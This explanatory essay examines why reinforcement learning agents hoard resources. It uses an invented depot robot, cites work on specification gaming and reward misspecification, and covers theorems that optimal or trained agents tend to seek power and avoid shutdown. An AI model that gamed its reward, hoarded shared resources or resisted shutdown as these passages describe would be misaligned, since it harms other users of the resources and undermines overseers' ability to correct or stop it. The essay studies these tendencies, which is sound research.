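# Resource hoarding by reinforcement learning agents: how it arises and whether it shows wanting

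## What a reinforcement learning agent is trained to do, and what counts as hoarding

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical score. Researchers call the program an agent and the score a reward. Developers have used the method to train programs that play games or control robots, and they now also use it to train language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

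Reinforcement learning agents sometimes collect or keep more of a resource than their task needs, such as keys in a maze, batteries in a warehouse or time on a computing cluster. Calling this hoarding suggests greed, though the behaviour alone may not justify that suggestion. A common explanation is that the designers defined the objective or the limits badly and the agent merely did what its training rewarded, so the behaviour shows neither reasoning nor desire. Judging that explanation requires knowing what training does to an agent and the different things people mean by the agent's "objective".

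### The training loop

In an invented example, a robot works a shift of 13 steps in a parcel depot. It shares a shelf of 8 batteries with other robots, and 5 parcels are waiting. In each step the robot takes one battery from the shelf, delivers one parcel, or waits. Each delivery uses up one battery and earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. The robot can carry any number of batteries. Its designers want it to take 5, deliver the 5 parcels and leave 3 batteries for the other robots.

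At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which here consists of the batteries on the shelf, the batteries in hand, the parcels left and the steps left. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. After the agent acts, the environment (everything outside the agent) supplies a reward and a new state, and this repeats until the shift, or episode, ends.

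What the training process tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, every delivery counts the same whenever it happens. With γ = 0.9, a delivery in step 2 counts 0.9 and a delivery in step 10 counts about 0.39.

Many algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps to its present policy. An action that earns no immediate reward can still be worth taking if it leads to reward later. Picking up a battery earns 0, but if one parcel remains and the robot will deliver it in the next step, then at γ = 0.9 the pick-up has a value of 0.9, which is the discounted reward for the delivery. After the fifth delivery, every state has a value of 0, however many batteries the robot holds.

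Training changes the policy by changing the weights. In one simple method the algorithm lets the robot play out a whole shift and then, for each action a that the robot took in a state s, applies the update

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for a small step size, G for the return from that step to the end of the shift, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives action a in state s. The last term, ∇ ln π(a|s), is the direction of weight change that most increases this probability. A large return makes the action much more likely in similar situations, while a return of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

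Suppose the robot happens to take all eight batteries first and then delivers the five parcels. Without discounting, a return of 5 follows each of the eight pick-ups, so the update strengthens all of them, even though the robot never used three of the batteries. Practical methods usually subtract an estimate of the value from G, so that only better-than-expected results strengthen an action, and they average over many shifts. Averaging eliminates pick-ups that make the robot miss a delivery, but not the three surplus ones, because a robot that waits during those steps also ends the shift with a return of 5.

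When training ends, developers usually fix the policy's weights and deploy it without the system that computed the reward, though some agents keep learning from reward in use. The deployed depot robot still takes in a state and produces an action, but it no longer receives a reward after a delivery. Past reward explains how the robot came to behave as it does, but the update rule doesn't guarantee that the policy represents reward at all.

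### Five batteries or eight

The shift lasts 13 steps, just long enough for the robot to empty the shelf with eight pick-ups and make five deliveries. If it makes five pick-ups instead of eight, it has three steps left for waiting. The table compares three ways of spending the shift.

| What the robot does | Batteries left on the shelf | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes and delivers in turn five times, then waits three steps | 3 | 5 | 3.09 |
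| Takes and delivers in turn five times, then takes the last three batteries | 0 | 5 | 3.09 |
| Takes all eight batteries, then delivers five parcels | 0 | 5 | 1.76 |

Without discounting, all three policies earn 5, the maximum, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Which one the robot learns depends on other things, such as its initial weights and the shifts it happened to play out early in training.

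Discounting makes the last of the three clearly worse, but only because it penalises delay. A robot that finishes its deliveries first and then clears the shelf loses no reward by doing so, so discounting doesn't solve the problem.

### Three things called the objective

The designers of the depot robot want five parcels delivered and three batteries left. That is the *intended objective*, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The *specified reward* is the number that the training process computes, here 1 for each delivery. The *behavioural objective* is the objective that an observer infers as the best description of what the trained policy does.

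Published work does not always distinguish the training reward from what the designers want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of the behavioural objective as the reward function an agent appears to optimise when it acts capably in a new environment but scores badly on the training reward. The paper calls the training reward the "intended objective". This does little harm in its experiments, because the reward matches what the experimenters want. In the depot, the two differ even before training begins, because the reward leaves out the wish for three spare batteries.

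Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for the inference from conduct to objective. Writing τ for an observed run and R for a candidate reward function, the probability of the candidate given the run is

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

that is, the probability of such a run from an agent pursuing R, multiplied by how plausible R was beforehand. A popular choice for p(τ | R) makes a run exponentially more probable the more of R it collects.

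Suppose we apply this method to a robot that delivers its five parcels and clears the shelf in every shift, and we compare two candidate reward functions. One rewards only deliveries, and the other adds a small bonus for each battery held at the end. Clearing the shelf is exactly as probable as waiting under the first candidate and more probable under the second. Each such shift therefore moves the estimate toward the candidate that rewards stock, even if the real training reward never did and the habit is an accident of early training. The paper also mentions setting p(τ | R) by training an algorithm on each candidate and recording the resulting runs. If training on deliveries alone often produced robots that clear the shelf, the same behaviour would be much weaker evidence of a preference for stock. A behavioural objective is therefore a summary of behaviour that depends on assumptions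 about how agents come to act, and Langosco and colleagues accept that more than one objective may fit the behaviour they report.

The distinction also matters because people often call hoarding agents "suboptimal", and a policy can be optimal for a badly chosen objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the block over, which raised the bottom face much more easily than stacking. This was a good solution under the specified reward, even though it did not achieve the intended objective.

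A reward that leaves out something the designers care about can rank a worse plan above a better one. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the designers of a cleaning robot care about several rooms but reward it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. Under the true reward, cleaning the attic still scores 1, but cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 2.

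The depot reward has a milder fault, since it ranks the good and bad plans equally. This is still misspecification, a mismatch between what the designers intended and the reward or constraints they specified. A better learning algorithm would not help. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed. A depot robot with eight batteries and five deliveries already earns the maximum reward, so if its behavior is called "suboptimal", the fault is in the objective rather than the policy.

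### Hoarding, saving and waste

Resource hoarding means acquiring or keeping more of a resource than the intended task requires. This definition describes behavior, whatever its cause. Because excess is judged against the intended objective, the robot that clears the shelf has hoarded three batteries even though it earns the highest possible return.

Prudent saving differs from hoarding because the task, properly described, calls for the reserve. If some of the batteries were dead, and the shelf might be bare when the robot came back for a replacement, the designers might well want it to carry spares. A robot that took six would then be doing its job. The number of batteries alone is not enough to tell saving from hoarding, because the same act can be either, depending on the depot.

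Hoarding is better judged by how much of a resource the task can use than by how much is available. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, uses a maze in which collecting a chest requires a key. Under the training goal, keys earn no reward and are useful only for collecting chests. An agent that can reach three chests can use three keys, so a fourth is surplus. Chests it cannot reach don't affect how many keys it should collect.

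Harder cases arise when the agent's own position gives it a reason to hold a reserve. Lee, Farmer and colleagues (2025) study agents that act on behalf of a person in tasks where running out of a resource can end the run. This limit changes the agent's trade-offs, and if it affects the agent and the person unequally, the agent's incentives can diverge from what the person wants. A reserve that protects the run may then be justified by the agent's reward but still be larger than the person's task requires. The excess is hoarding on the definition given here.

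Wasting a resource, unlike hoarding it, means using it up for no purpose. A robot that fitted two batteries to every parcel would empty the shelf after four deliveries, as a hoarder could, but it would have no batteries left to return. The hoarder's three batteries could still be put back on the shelf.

That possibility matters because the surplus harms the other robots, whose deliveries do not count toward this robot's reward. Much of the long literature on shared resources of this kind is about the tragedy of the commons, in which self-interested users fail to reach an outcome that is good for the group. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies groups of agents that learn independently while drawing on a common stock, and examines how exclusion, sustainability and inequality are related. The depot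 is much simpler, because only one robot learns and the needs of the others appear only in the designers' intentions.

### The two claims in dispute

People often claim that agents like the depot robot must want something because they maximise reward. Researchers encourage this claim by routinely describing reward as the agent's goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising a reward signal. Even if that hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply that everything that maximises reward has goals, so the claim about wanting needs a separate argument. That argument must also specify whether "maximising" describes what the training algorithm does, the finished policy's high score, or something the policy itself aims at. What else wanting requires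 is a question for theories of desire.

The other claim, the specification explanation, is that hoarding results from badly defined objectives and constraints and so shows no reasoning or desire. Krakovna and colleagues support the first half of this claim, attributing behaviour like the block-flipping to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". However, they use "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. The broader the term, the more kinds of hoarding it will cover and the less it will explain about any one of them. In the depot, the faulty reward explains why nothing in training discouraged the surplus, but not why one robot takes eight batteries when another, trained on the same reward, takes five.

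The "and so" in the specification explanation is a separate step, and this is where the two claims conflict. If maximising reward implies wanting, then a robot trained on a bad reward wants the wrong thing, and the bad specification is the source of that want. If it does not, the depot robot may have cleared its shelf without wanting anything, though the faulty reward alone would not prove that it wanted nothing.

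## Rewards that pay for the stock itself

In the depot, a reward for deliveries alone ranks five batteries and eight equally, but a small bonus for taking batteries makes eight the better choice. In a larger depot, a robot that begins with random actions might work many shifts before it happens to fetch a battery and deliver a parcel with it. Until then, every return is zero and its weights don't change. Designers often address this by rewarding an intermediate step as well. Suppose they add 0.1 for every battery taken. The intended shift, with five pick-ups and five deliveries, now returns 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. If the robot takes all eight batteries and still delivers five parcels, the shift returns 5 + 0.8 = 5.8.

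Each surplus pick-up now earns 0.1 more than waiting. Discounting does little to prevent this, since at γ = 0.9 a robot that finishes its deliveries and then clears the shelf still earns about 0.09 more than one that waits. The reward and the length of the shift are enough to predict that a competent learner will take three more batteries than it needs, regardless of how its policy works internally.

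The length of the shift matters because pick-ups take time. In a ten-step shift, picking up a sixth battery would leave the robot time for one fewer delivery, so it would lose a reward of 1 to gain 0.1. It would therefore take five batteries, as intended, and the designers might not notice their mistake until a day with fewer deliveries left the robot with spare steps.

Rewarding an agent for holding a resource can do more damage than rewarding it for collecting one. Suppose the designers replace the bonus for pick-ups with a reward of 0.3 for each battery the robot holds at the end of every step. The robot then earns the most by collecting all eight batteries first and delaying its deliveries. Because the holding reward recurs at every step, using a battery for an early delivery forfeits more than using it for a late one. A delivery in the last step forfeits 0.3, but one made with five steps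 left, counting the current one, forfeits 1.5 and earns only 1. Deliveries are worth making only in the last three steps, so two parcels stay in the depot.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a well-known early account of an agent drawn away from its task by a reward for collecting things. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average about 20 percent more than human players.

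This behavior is related to hoarding but is not an example of it. The race does not use up points, and the targets reappear, so the agent neither builds up a reserve nor deprives others of anything they need. Like the depot robot, the boat gets a reward for an intermediate item that its designers meant as a sign of progress.

### A bonus that the designers take back

An agent rewarded for progress toward a goal can also collect reward by moving in a loop. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle the goal and never completed the task. Such a loop yields net reward only if the agent gains more by approaching the goal than it loses by moving away.

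Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a reward for progress without creating this kind of profit. The designers choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s', they then add

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Whatever potential they choose, the policies that were optimal before remain optimal. The method is called potential-based shaping.

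In the depot, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of batteries in hand, with no discounting. Taking a battery raises the potential and adds 0.1 to the reward. Delivering a parcel uses up a battery, which lowers the potential and subtracts 0.1 from the reward. When the shift ends, the potential goes to zero, so the robot loses 0.1 for each battery it still holds. The intended shift has a return of 5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5.0. A shift with eight pick-ups has a return of 5 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 5.0.

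The cancellation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards sum to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All policies start from the same state, and the final potential is zero by construction. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, which in the depot is nothing, and cannot change their order. If the designers forgot to settle up at the end of the shift, the robot with three spare batteries would keep 0.3 and hoarding would pay again. With discounting, the formula also contains a charge for holding. At γ = 0.9, a robot that waits with three batteries in hand receives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03 in that step.

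Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward of any other form may make some policy optimal that was not optimal before, unless the designers know more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.) *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful applications in robotics have nevertheless used simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

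Potential-based shaping fixes only the fault that the bonus introduced. In the depot, it restores the tie between five batteries and eight, but the reward still doesn't include the designers' wish for three spares. The guarantee also doesn't determine which of the tied policies the robot learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but takes its initial estimates of each action's return from the potential. A potential based on stock therefore works like an initial guess that holding batteries is valuable. Where the true returns are equal, that guess could lead the robot to choose eight.

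### Mixing means with ends

A battery is a means to a delivery, so a bonus for holding batteries treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues ask how much a reward can mix the two before it does serious harm. They give a small example in which a slight mixture leads to the worst possible result, even though the bonus rewards the agent for getting into positions that people rightly regard as promising.

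The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. A successful attempt takes the agent to an instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues show that the best policy always moves on and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the average is about 1.12, although the agent spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state.

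Now suppose the training reward at the instrumental goal is 1.5 instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else. The agent collects 1.5 per step if it stays there but only about 1.26 if it moves on, because each visit to the terminal goal commits it to another long wait. A policy that maximises the training reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal forever, and its true average reward will be −1, the lowest that any policy can get in this example.

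The formal result concerns training rewards r̂ that blend the true reward r with the value function V*, which here gives the future reward expected from a state relative to the best long-run average. Up to a change of scale and a constant, such a blend has the form

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β, the degree of conflation, lies above 0 and at most 1. The theorem fixes any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for r̂ has a true average reward of −1. The reason is that the instrumental goal, one step from the prize, has nearly as high a value as the terminal goal itself. Even a small share of that value outweighs the cost of standing there. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the paper's formulas put the tipping point at a β of about 0.13. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 0.02 is enough.

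Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. Some states have high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average. The depot partly fits because it has only five parcels to deliver and picking up a battery earns nothing in itself. But it also has only eight batteries, which limits what the robot can gain from the pick-up bonus. A depot with an endless supply of batteries and a long wait between parcels would be closer to the three-state example.

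The depot bonus is also a cruder mistake than conflating reward with value. It gives the robot a flat bonus for a sixth battery even when the robot already has enough for every parcel. A reward copied from the value function would add nothing for that battery, because it has no value.

Rewards for means can arise even when nobody writes them down. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and a common method assumes that people choose the clip with more reward. But a person may instead prefer the clip that ends in a better position. Suppose the clips are single moves from the same state, and people judge the resulting positions by their optimal value, V*. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward then equals V* plus a constant, which completely conflates reward with value. People who preferred clips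 ending with a key or a battery in hand could in this way produce a reward for stock without intending to.

Marklund and colleagues cite some evidence of this from a video game. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent played Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It got stuck at a means to its goal, though it gathered nothing. Marklund and colleagues' theorem applies only to their three-state example, and they expect that learned rewards in real settings will rarely be an exact blend of reward and value. It is still not known how often slight mixing causes severe harm outside such examples.

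### What the reward leaves out

A reward for stock also does not depend on who else could have used it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an agent's objective omits some of the things people care about and all of those things draw on a limited resource.

In the model, a person's utility depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are feasible, and raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The agent is given a proxy objective that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the others. The agent changes the world gradually, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible.

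If this process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then go up, so the process would not have settled.

In the depot, the attributes are the batteries in the robot's hand and the batteries on the shelf, which together cannot exceed eight. Maximizing a reward that always rises with batteries in hand and ignores the shelf will leave the shelf empty. This holds even though the designers have no use for a sixth battery in the robot's hand, because, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, this part of the argument requires only the proxy to keep rising, not the true utility. The theorem does not apply to the original reward for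 deliveries, which stops rising once the robot has enough batteries for its parcels. The robot could still empty the shelf under that reward, but it would have to do so to maximize a bonus for stock.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that emptying the omitted attributes can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility under two further conditions: pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first and then falls, and the same happens with every other pair. If no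 attribute can go below zero, the loss is limited. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute, and splitting everything equally between two attributes gives about 14.1.

Neth objects that these conditions do not identify the right cases. If the omitted attribute can fall only so far, the final result can still be better than the starting point. In one of his examples, two goods compete for resources and the agent maximises only the first. If it starts with 2 units of each, it ends with about 4.25 of the first and none of the second, so the total rises slightly from 4. If it starts with 3 of each, the same policy lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. The conditions also exclude any utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can fail there too.

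He proposes two simpler tests. The first is whether every best outcome keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The second is whether some omitted attribute matters so much that losing it entirely would be worse than the starting point, whatever the gains elsewhere. The depot passes the first test because the best outcome leaves three batteries on the shelf. Whether it passes the second depends on the other robots. If the designers would rather have five deliveries and an empty shelf than no deliveries, the hoarding robot is better than no robot, though they could have had a better one.

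Adding the missing attribute to the reward may not solve the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people care about but weigh the trade-offs differently than people do. They show that for any outcome where one attribute can improve only at another's expense, some such proxy will steer toward that outcome, even if people value it very little. They state clearly that this gives no estimate of how likely training is to produce such a proxy. Suppose the depot's designers keep the bonus of 0.1 per pick-up and add 0.05 for each battery left on the shelf at the end. Clearing the shelf still returns 5.8, more than the 5.65 from the intended shift.

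Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals as the balance of attributes changes. In their model, this can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can respond. Designers who saw the shelf running low could stop rewarding pick-ups, but making sure someone is watching the shelf is harder.

### Rewards with a ceiling

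The argument about omitted attributes depends on a reward that never stops rising, so an obvious repair is to make the reward level off. The bonus for each extra battery has to stop, or fall below some penalty for taking it. Diminishing returns alone are not enough, because if each battery adds half as much reward as the one before, the eighth still adds something, and a robot with time to spare will take it. If the energy used in each pick-up reduced the reward by 0.01, the halving bonus would not justify a sixth battery, which would add only about 0.003, though the flat bonus of 0.1 would still justify all eight.

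A hard ceiling gives a reward of 0.1 for each of the first five batteries and nothing after that. Both shifts then return 5.5, so the robot again has no incentive to choose one over the other. The ceiling lets the robot take more than five batteries, unlike a cap on how many it may take, but it also has to match the day's work. With only two parcels waiting, a ceiling of five rewards the robot for three batteries it cannot use.

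Theories of animal motivation suggest a reward that turns against excess. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit. An animal has a set point for each regulated quantity, such as its glucose level or temperature, and its drive D is a measure of how far its internal state H is from the set points. The reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in drive:

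r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

When a hungry animal eats, it moves closer to its set point and receives a positive reward. Eating past the set point moves it away again and produces a negative reward.

Whether a depot robot hoards depends on the set point. The table compares several additions to the basic reward of 1 per delivery, with no discounting and no settlement at the end of the shift.

| Added reward | Takes 5, delivers 5 | Takes 8, delivers 5 |
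|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every battery taken | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 for the first battery, then half as much for each further one | 5.194 | 5.199 |
| 0.1 for each of the first five batteries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 for each step closer to holding five batteries, −0.1 for each step away | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 for each step closer to holding as many batteries as there are parcels left, −0.1 for each step away | 5.5 | 5.2 |

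A fixed set point of five batteries encourages hoarding. The robot loses reward whenever a delivery takes it below five, so it does better to end the shift with three batteries than with none. The last version uses the gap between the batteries in hand and the parcels still waiting. A delivery reduces both by one, so the gap stays the same, while every surplus pick-up widens it. This is the only reward in the table that makes the intended shift strictly better than hoarding.

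A homeostatic reward is calculated much like potential-based shaping, with the drive as a negative potential, but nothing is subtracted at the end to cancel the agent's gains. This lets the reward change the ranking of policies, as it is meant to, while shaping would leave the ranking unchanged.

Without discounting, the sum of homeostatic rewards is just the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A robot that could return batteries to the shelf might hold all eight for most of a long shift, put three back just before the end and lose nothing, even if other robots had needed them in the meantime. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting removes this loophole. Over an unending run, the discounted sum of rewards works out as

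D(H₀) − (1 − γ)[D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

so for any γ below 1, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps discounted deviations from the set point smallest. Time spent with a surplus now costs something, although less the later it comes.

A set point removes the reward for excess only if the agent measures its own deficit accurately. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce its deficit, and they use errors in that estimate to explain overeating of very palatable food. Similarly, a depot robot whose counter missed the batteries in a second tray would keep earning reward for taking more. An agent may also keep accumulating out of habit under a bounded reward.

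## Resources kept because they may be useful later

An agent can gain by accumulating a resource even when its reward gives nothing for holding it. Suppose the depot robot again has its original reward, 1 for each delivery and nothing for batteries, but the shelf now locks after step 13. With probability 0.1, three more parcels then arrive. Only a robot that already holds spare batteries can deliver those parcels.

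Three spare batteries are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to this robot. Its expected return is 5.3 if it takes all eight batteries and 5 if it takes only enough for the ordinary parcels, so the two plans no longer tie. At γ = 0.9, the gain is still about 0.07 if the robot takes the spares last. A competent learner with enough experience of late parcels will therefore take all eight, whatever its initial weights were.

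The spare batteries have instrumental value, the value something has as a means to a later reward. At the end of step 13, a state with three batteries in hand now has a value of 0.3 instead of 0.

Suppose the other robots lose 0.5 for each battery missing from the shelf. Clearing the shelf then makes them lose 1.5, five times what the robot gains, and designers who care about both would want the three batteries to stay where they are. The robot is hoarding, and neither its reward nor any constraint makes it take the others' loss into account. If late parcels arrived with probability p, the robot would gain 3p from the reserve, which would exceed the others' loss whenever p was above 0.5. The robot would take the spares at any p above zero, whether or not its gain exceeded their loss.

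The right reserve may also be only some of the spare batteries. Suppose the chance of at least one late parcel is 0.6, of at least two 0.3, and of all three 0.1. The first spare battery is worth 0.6 and taking it loses the others 0.5, so the designers want the robot to take it. The second and third are worth only 0.3 and 0.1, and taking each loses the others the same amount. The robot takes all three and hoards two of them.

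An experimenter could check whether late parcels explain the spares by training the robot in altered depots. If each pick-up carried an energy penalty of 0.01, a robot that never had late parcels would do best to take five batteries, while one that had three late parcels in a tenth of its shifts would still do best to take eight. Keeping the shelf open, with three batteries set aside for late parcels, should also reduce the number it takes to five, because the robot could fetch the extra three when needed.

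### How useful a position is on average

The depot calculation depends on knowing the reward. A broader claim, called instrumental convergence, is that some things help with so many goals that most capable agents would seek them, whatever their goals were. Money is a common example, and so is staying in operation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal version of this idea. They measure the usefulness of a position by averaging over many possible rewards:

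POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and γ is the discount factor. R is a reward function, which in this setting assigns a number to each state, and V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get under R starting from s. E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor at the front turns the sum over future steps into an average per step, because γ + γ² + γ³ + … adds up to γ/(1 − γ).

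A small example is the robot after the shelf has locked, with one late parcel waiting. Without a battery, the robot stays empty-handed forever, but with one it can keep the battery or deliver the parcel, and it can remain in either state indefinitely. Let the reward for each of the three states (empty-handed, holding, delivered) be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The empty-handed robot gets the same reward R at every step, so V* is R/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to R, which averages 1/2. The robot with a battery can settle, from the next step on, in whichever of its two states has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. Turner and colleagues get the same two figures for positions with this structure.

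Each additional spare battery adds less to the robot's POWER. Suppose three late parcels are waiting and γ is close to 1, so the time spent on deliveries hardly matters. A robot with up to three spares can stop after any number of deliveries its batteries allow. The first spare raises its POWER from 0.5 to about 0.67, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.8. A fourth adds nothing because there is no parcel left to use it on.

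These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the reward were always 1 for being empty-handed and 0 for everything else, having no battery would be the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with all its rearrangements, which assign the same numbers to different states. Suppose the rewards for the three states are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, the empty-handed state gets the 10, so the robot does best in the long run to leave the battery on the shelf before it locks. In the other four, the 10 goes to a state that requires a battery, so the robot does best to take one.

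The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the possible futures from one position include a copy of the possible futures from another, with the states relabelled. Then, for any distribution of rewards, at least as many of its rearrangements give more POWER to the first position as give more to the second. Swapping the rewards of matching states proves this, because it turns each arrangement that favours the position with fewer options into a different one that favours the other position.

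Turner and colleagues prove similar results about which actions are optimal. One is that when agents maximising their long-run average reward can reach several states that they could occupy forever, they tend not to end up in any particular one of them. Many models represent shutdown as a state of this kind, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most rearrangements. Results about actions apply most naturally to irreversible choices. In the depot, the lock on the shelf makes the choice irreversible. Until the lock closes, a robot loses nothing by leaving a battery on the shelf, as long as no other robot takes it.

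Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their model also has no measure of how much a task requires, so seeking POWER is not the same as hoarding. The "most" in their theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some arrangements much more likely than others.

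### Trained agents

These theorems concern optimal policies, but trained agents are seldom optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that the counting argument doesn't require optimality, only a "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one that people can redirect by changing its settings. Suppose the procedure leads either to a small set of outcomes A or to a larger set B. If each setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and all these rearrangements are distinct, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

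The procedure does not have to maximise anything. In one of the paper's examples, the setting is a whole number from 1 to 6 and the procedure picks A only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that picks A at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also imagine a version of the game Montezuma's Revenge that rewards the agent at the end of the episode for each item it is carrying. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms further on. If a training algorithm can explore as far as the sword but produces an agent that stays in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the two items will instead produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. DQN, an early algorithm for training neural networks by reinforcement learning, explored too poorly to get out of the first room, whichever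 items were rewarded. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so to show stronger tendencies to keep options open. But the items earn reward directly, so the example gives no evidence that trained agents build up reserves for later use.

These counts ignore some information that training gives about an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to use it. They assume that the agent learns a goal and represent that goal as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training, and where it can either shut down or do something else. Rewards for unfamiliar states have no effect on what was optimal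 in training, so rearranging them always produces another compatible goal.

Suppose one of these goals makes shutdown the best choice. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it may be able to keep returning to n other states. If its discount factor is high enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of these n states makes avoiding shutdown the better choice. So for every goal that makes shutdown the better choice, there are n others that make avoiding it better, and avoiding shutdown is better for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With n = 9, that is at least 90 percent.

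Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal in the compatible set. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with the complete break between training and the new situation. Their result concerns shutdown, so it does not directly predict hoarding. To get a similar result for a robot hoarding batteries, researchers would have to show that most goals compatible with its training favour taking more batteries, and justify treating those goals as equally likely.

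### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such results support much weaker conclusions than people draw from them. He distinguishes the claim that something would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that AI endangers humanity requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower people permanently.

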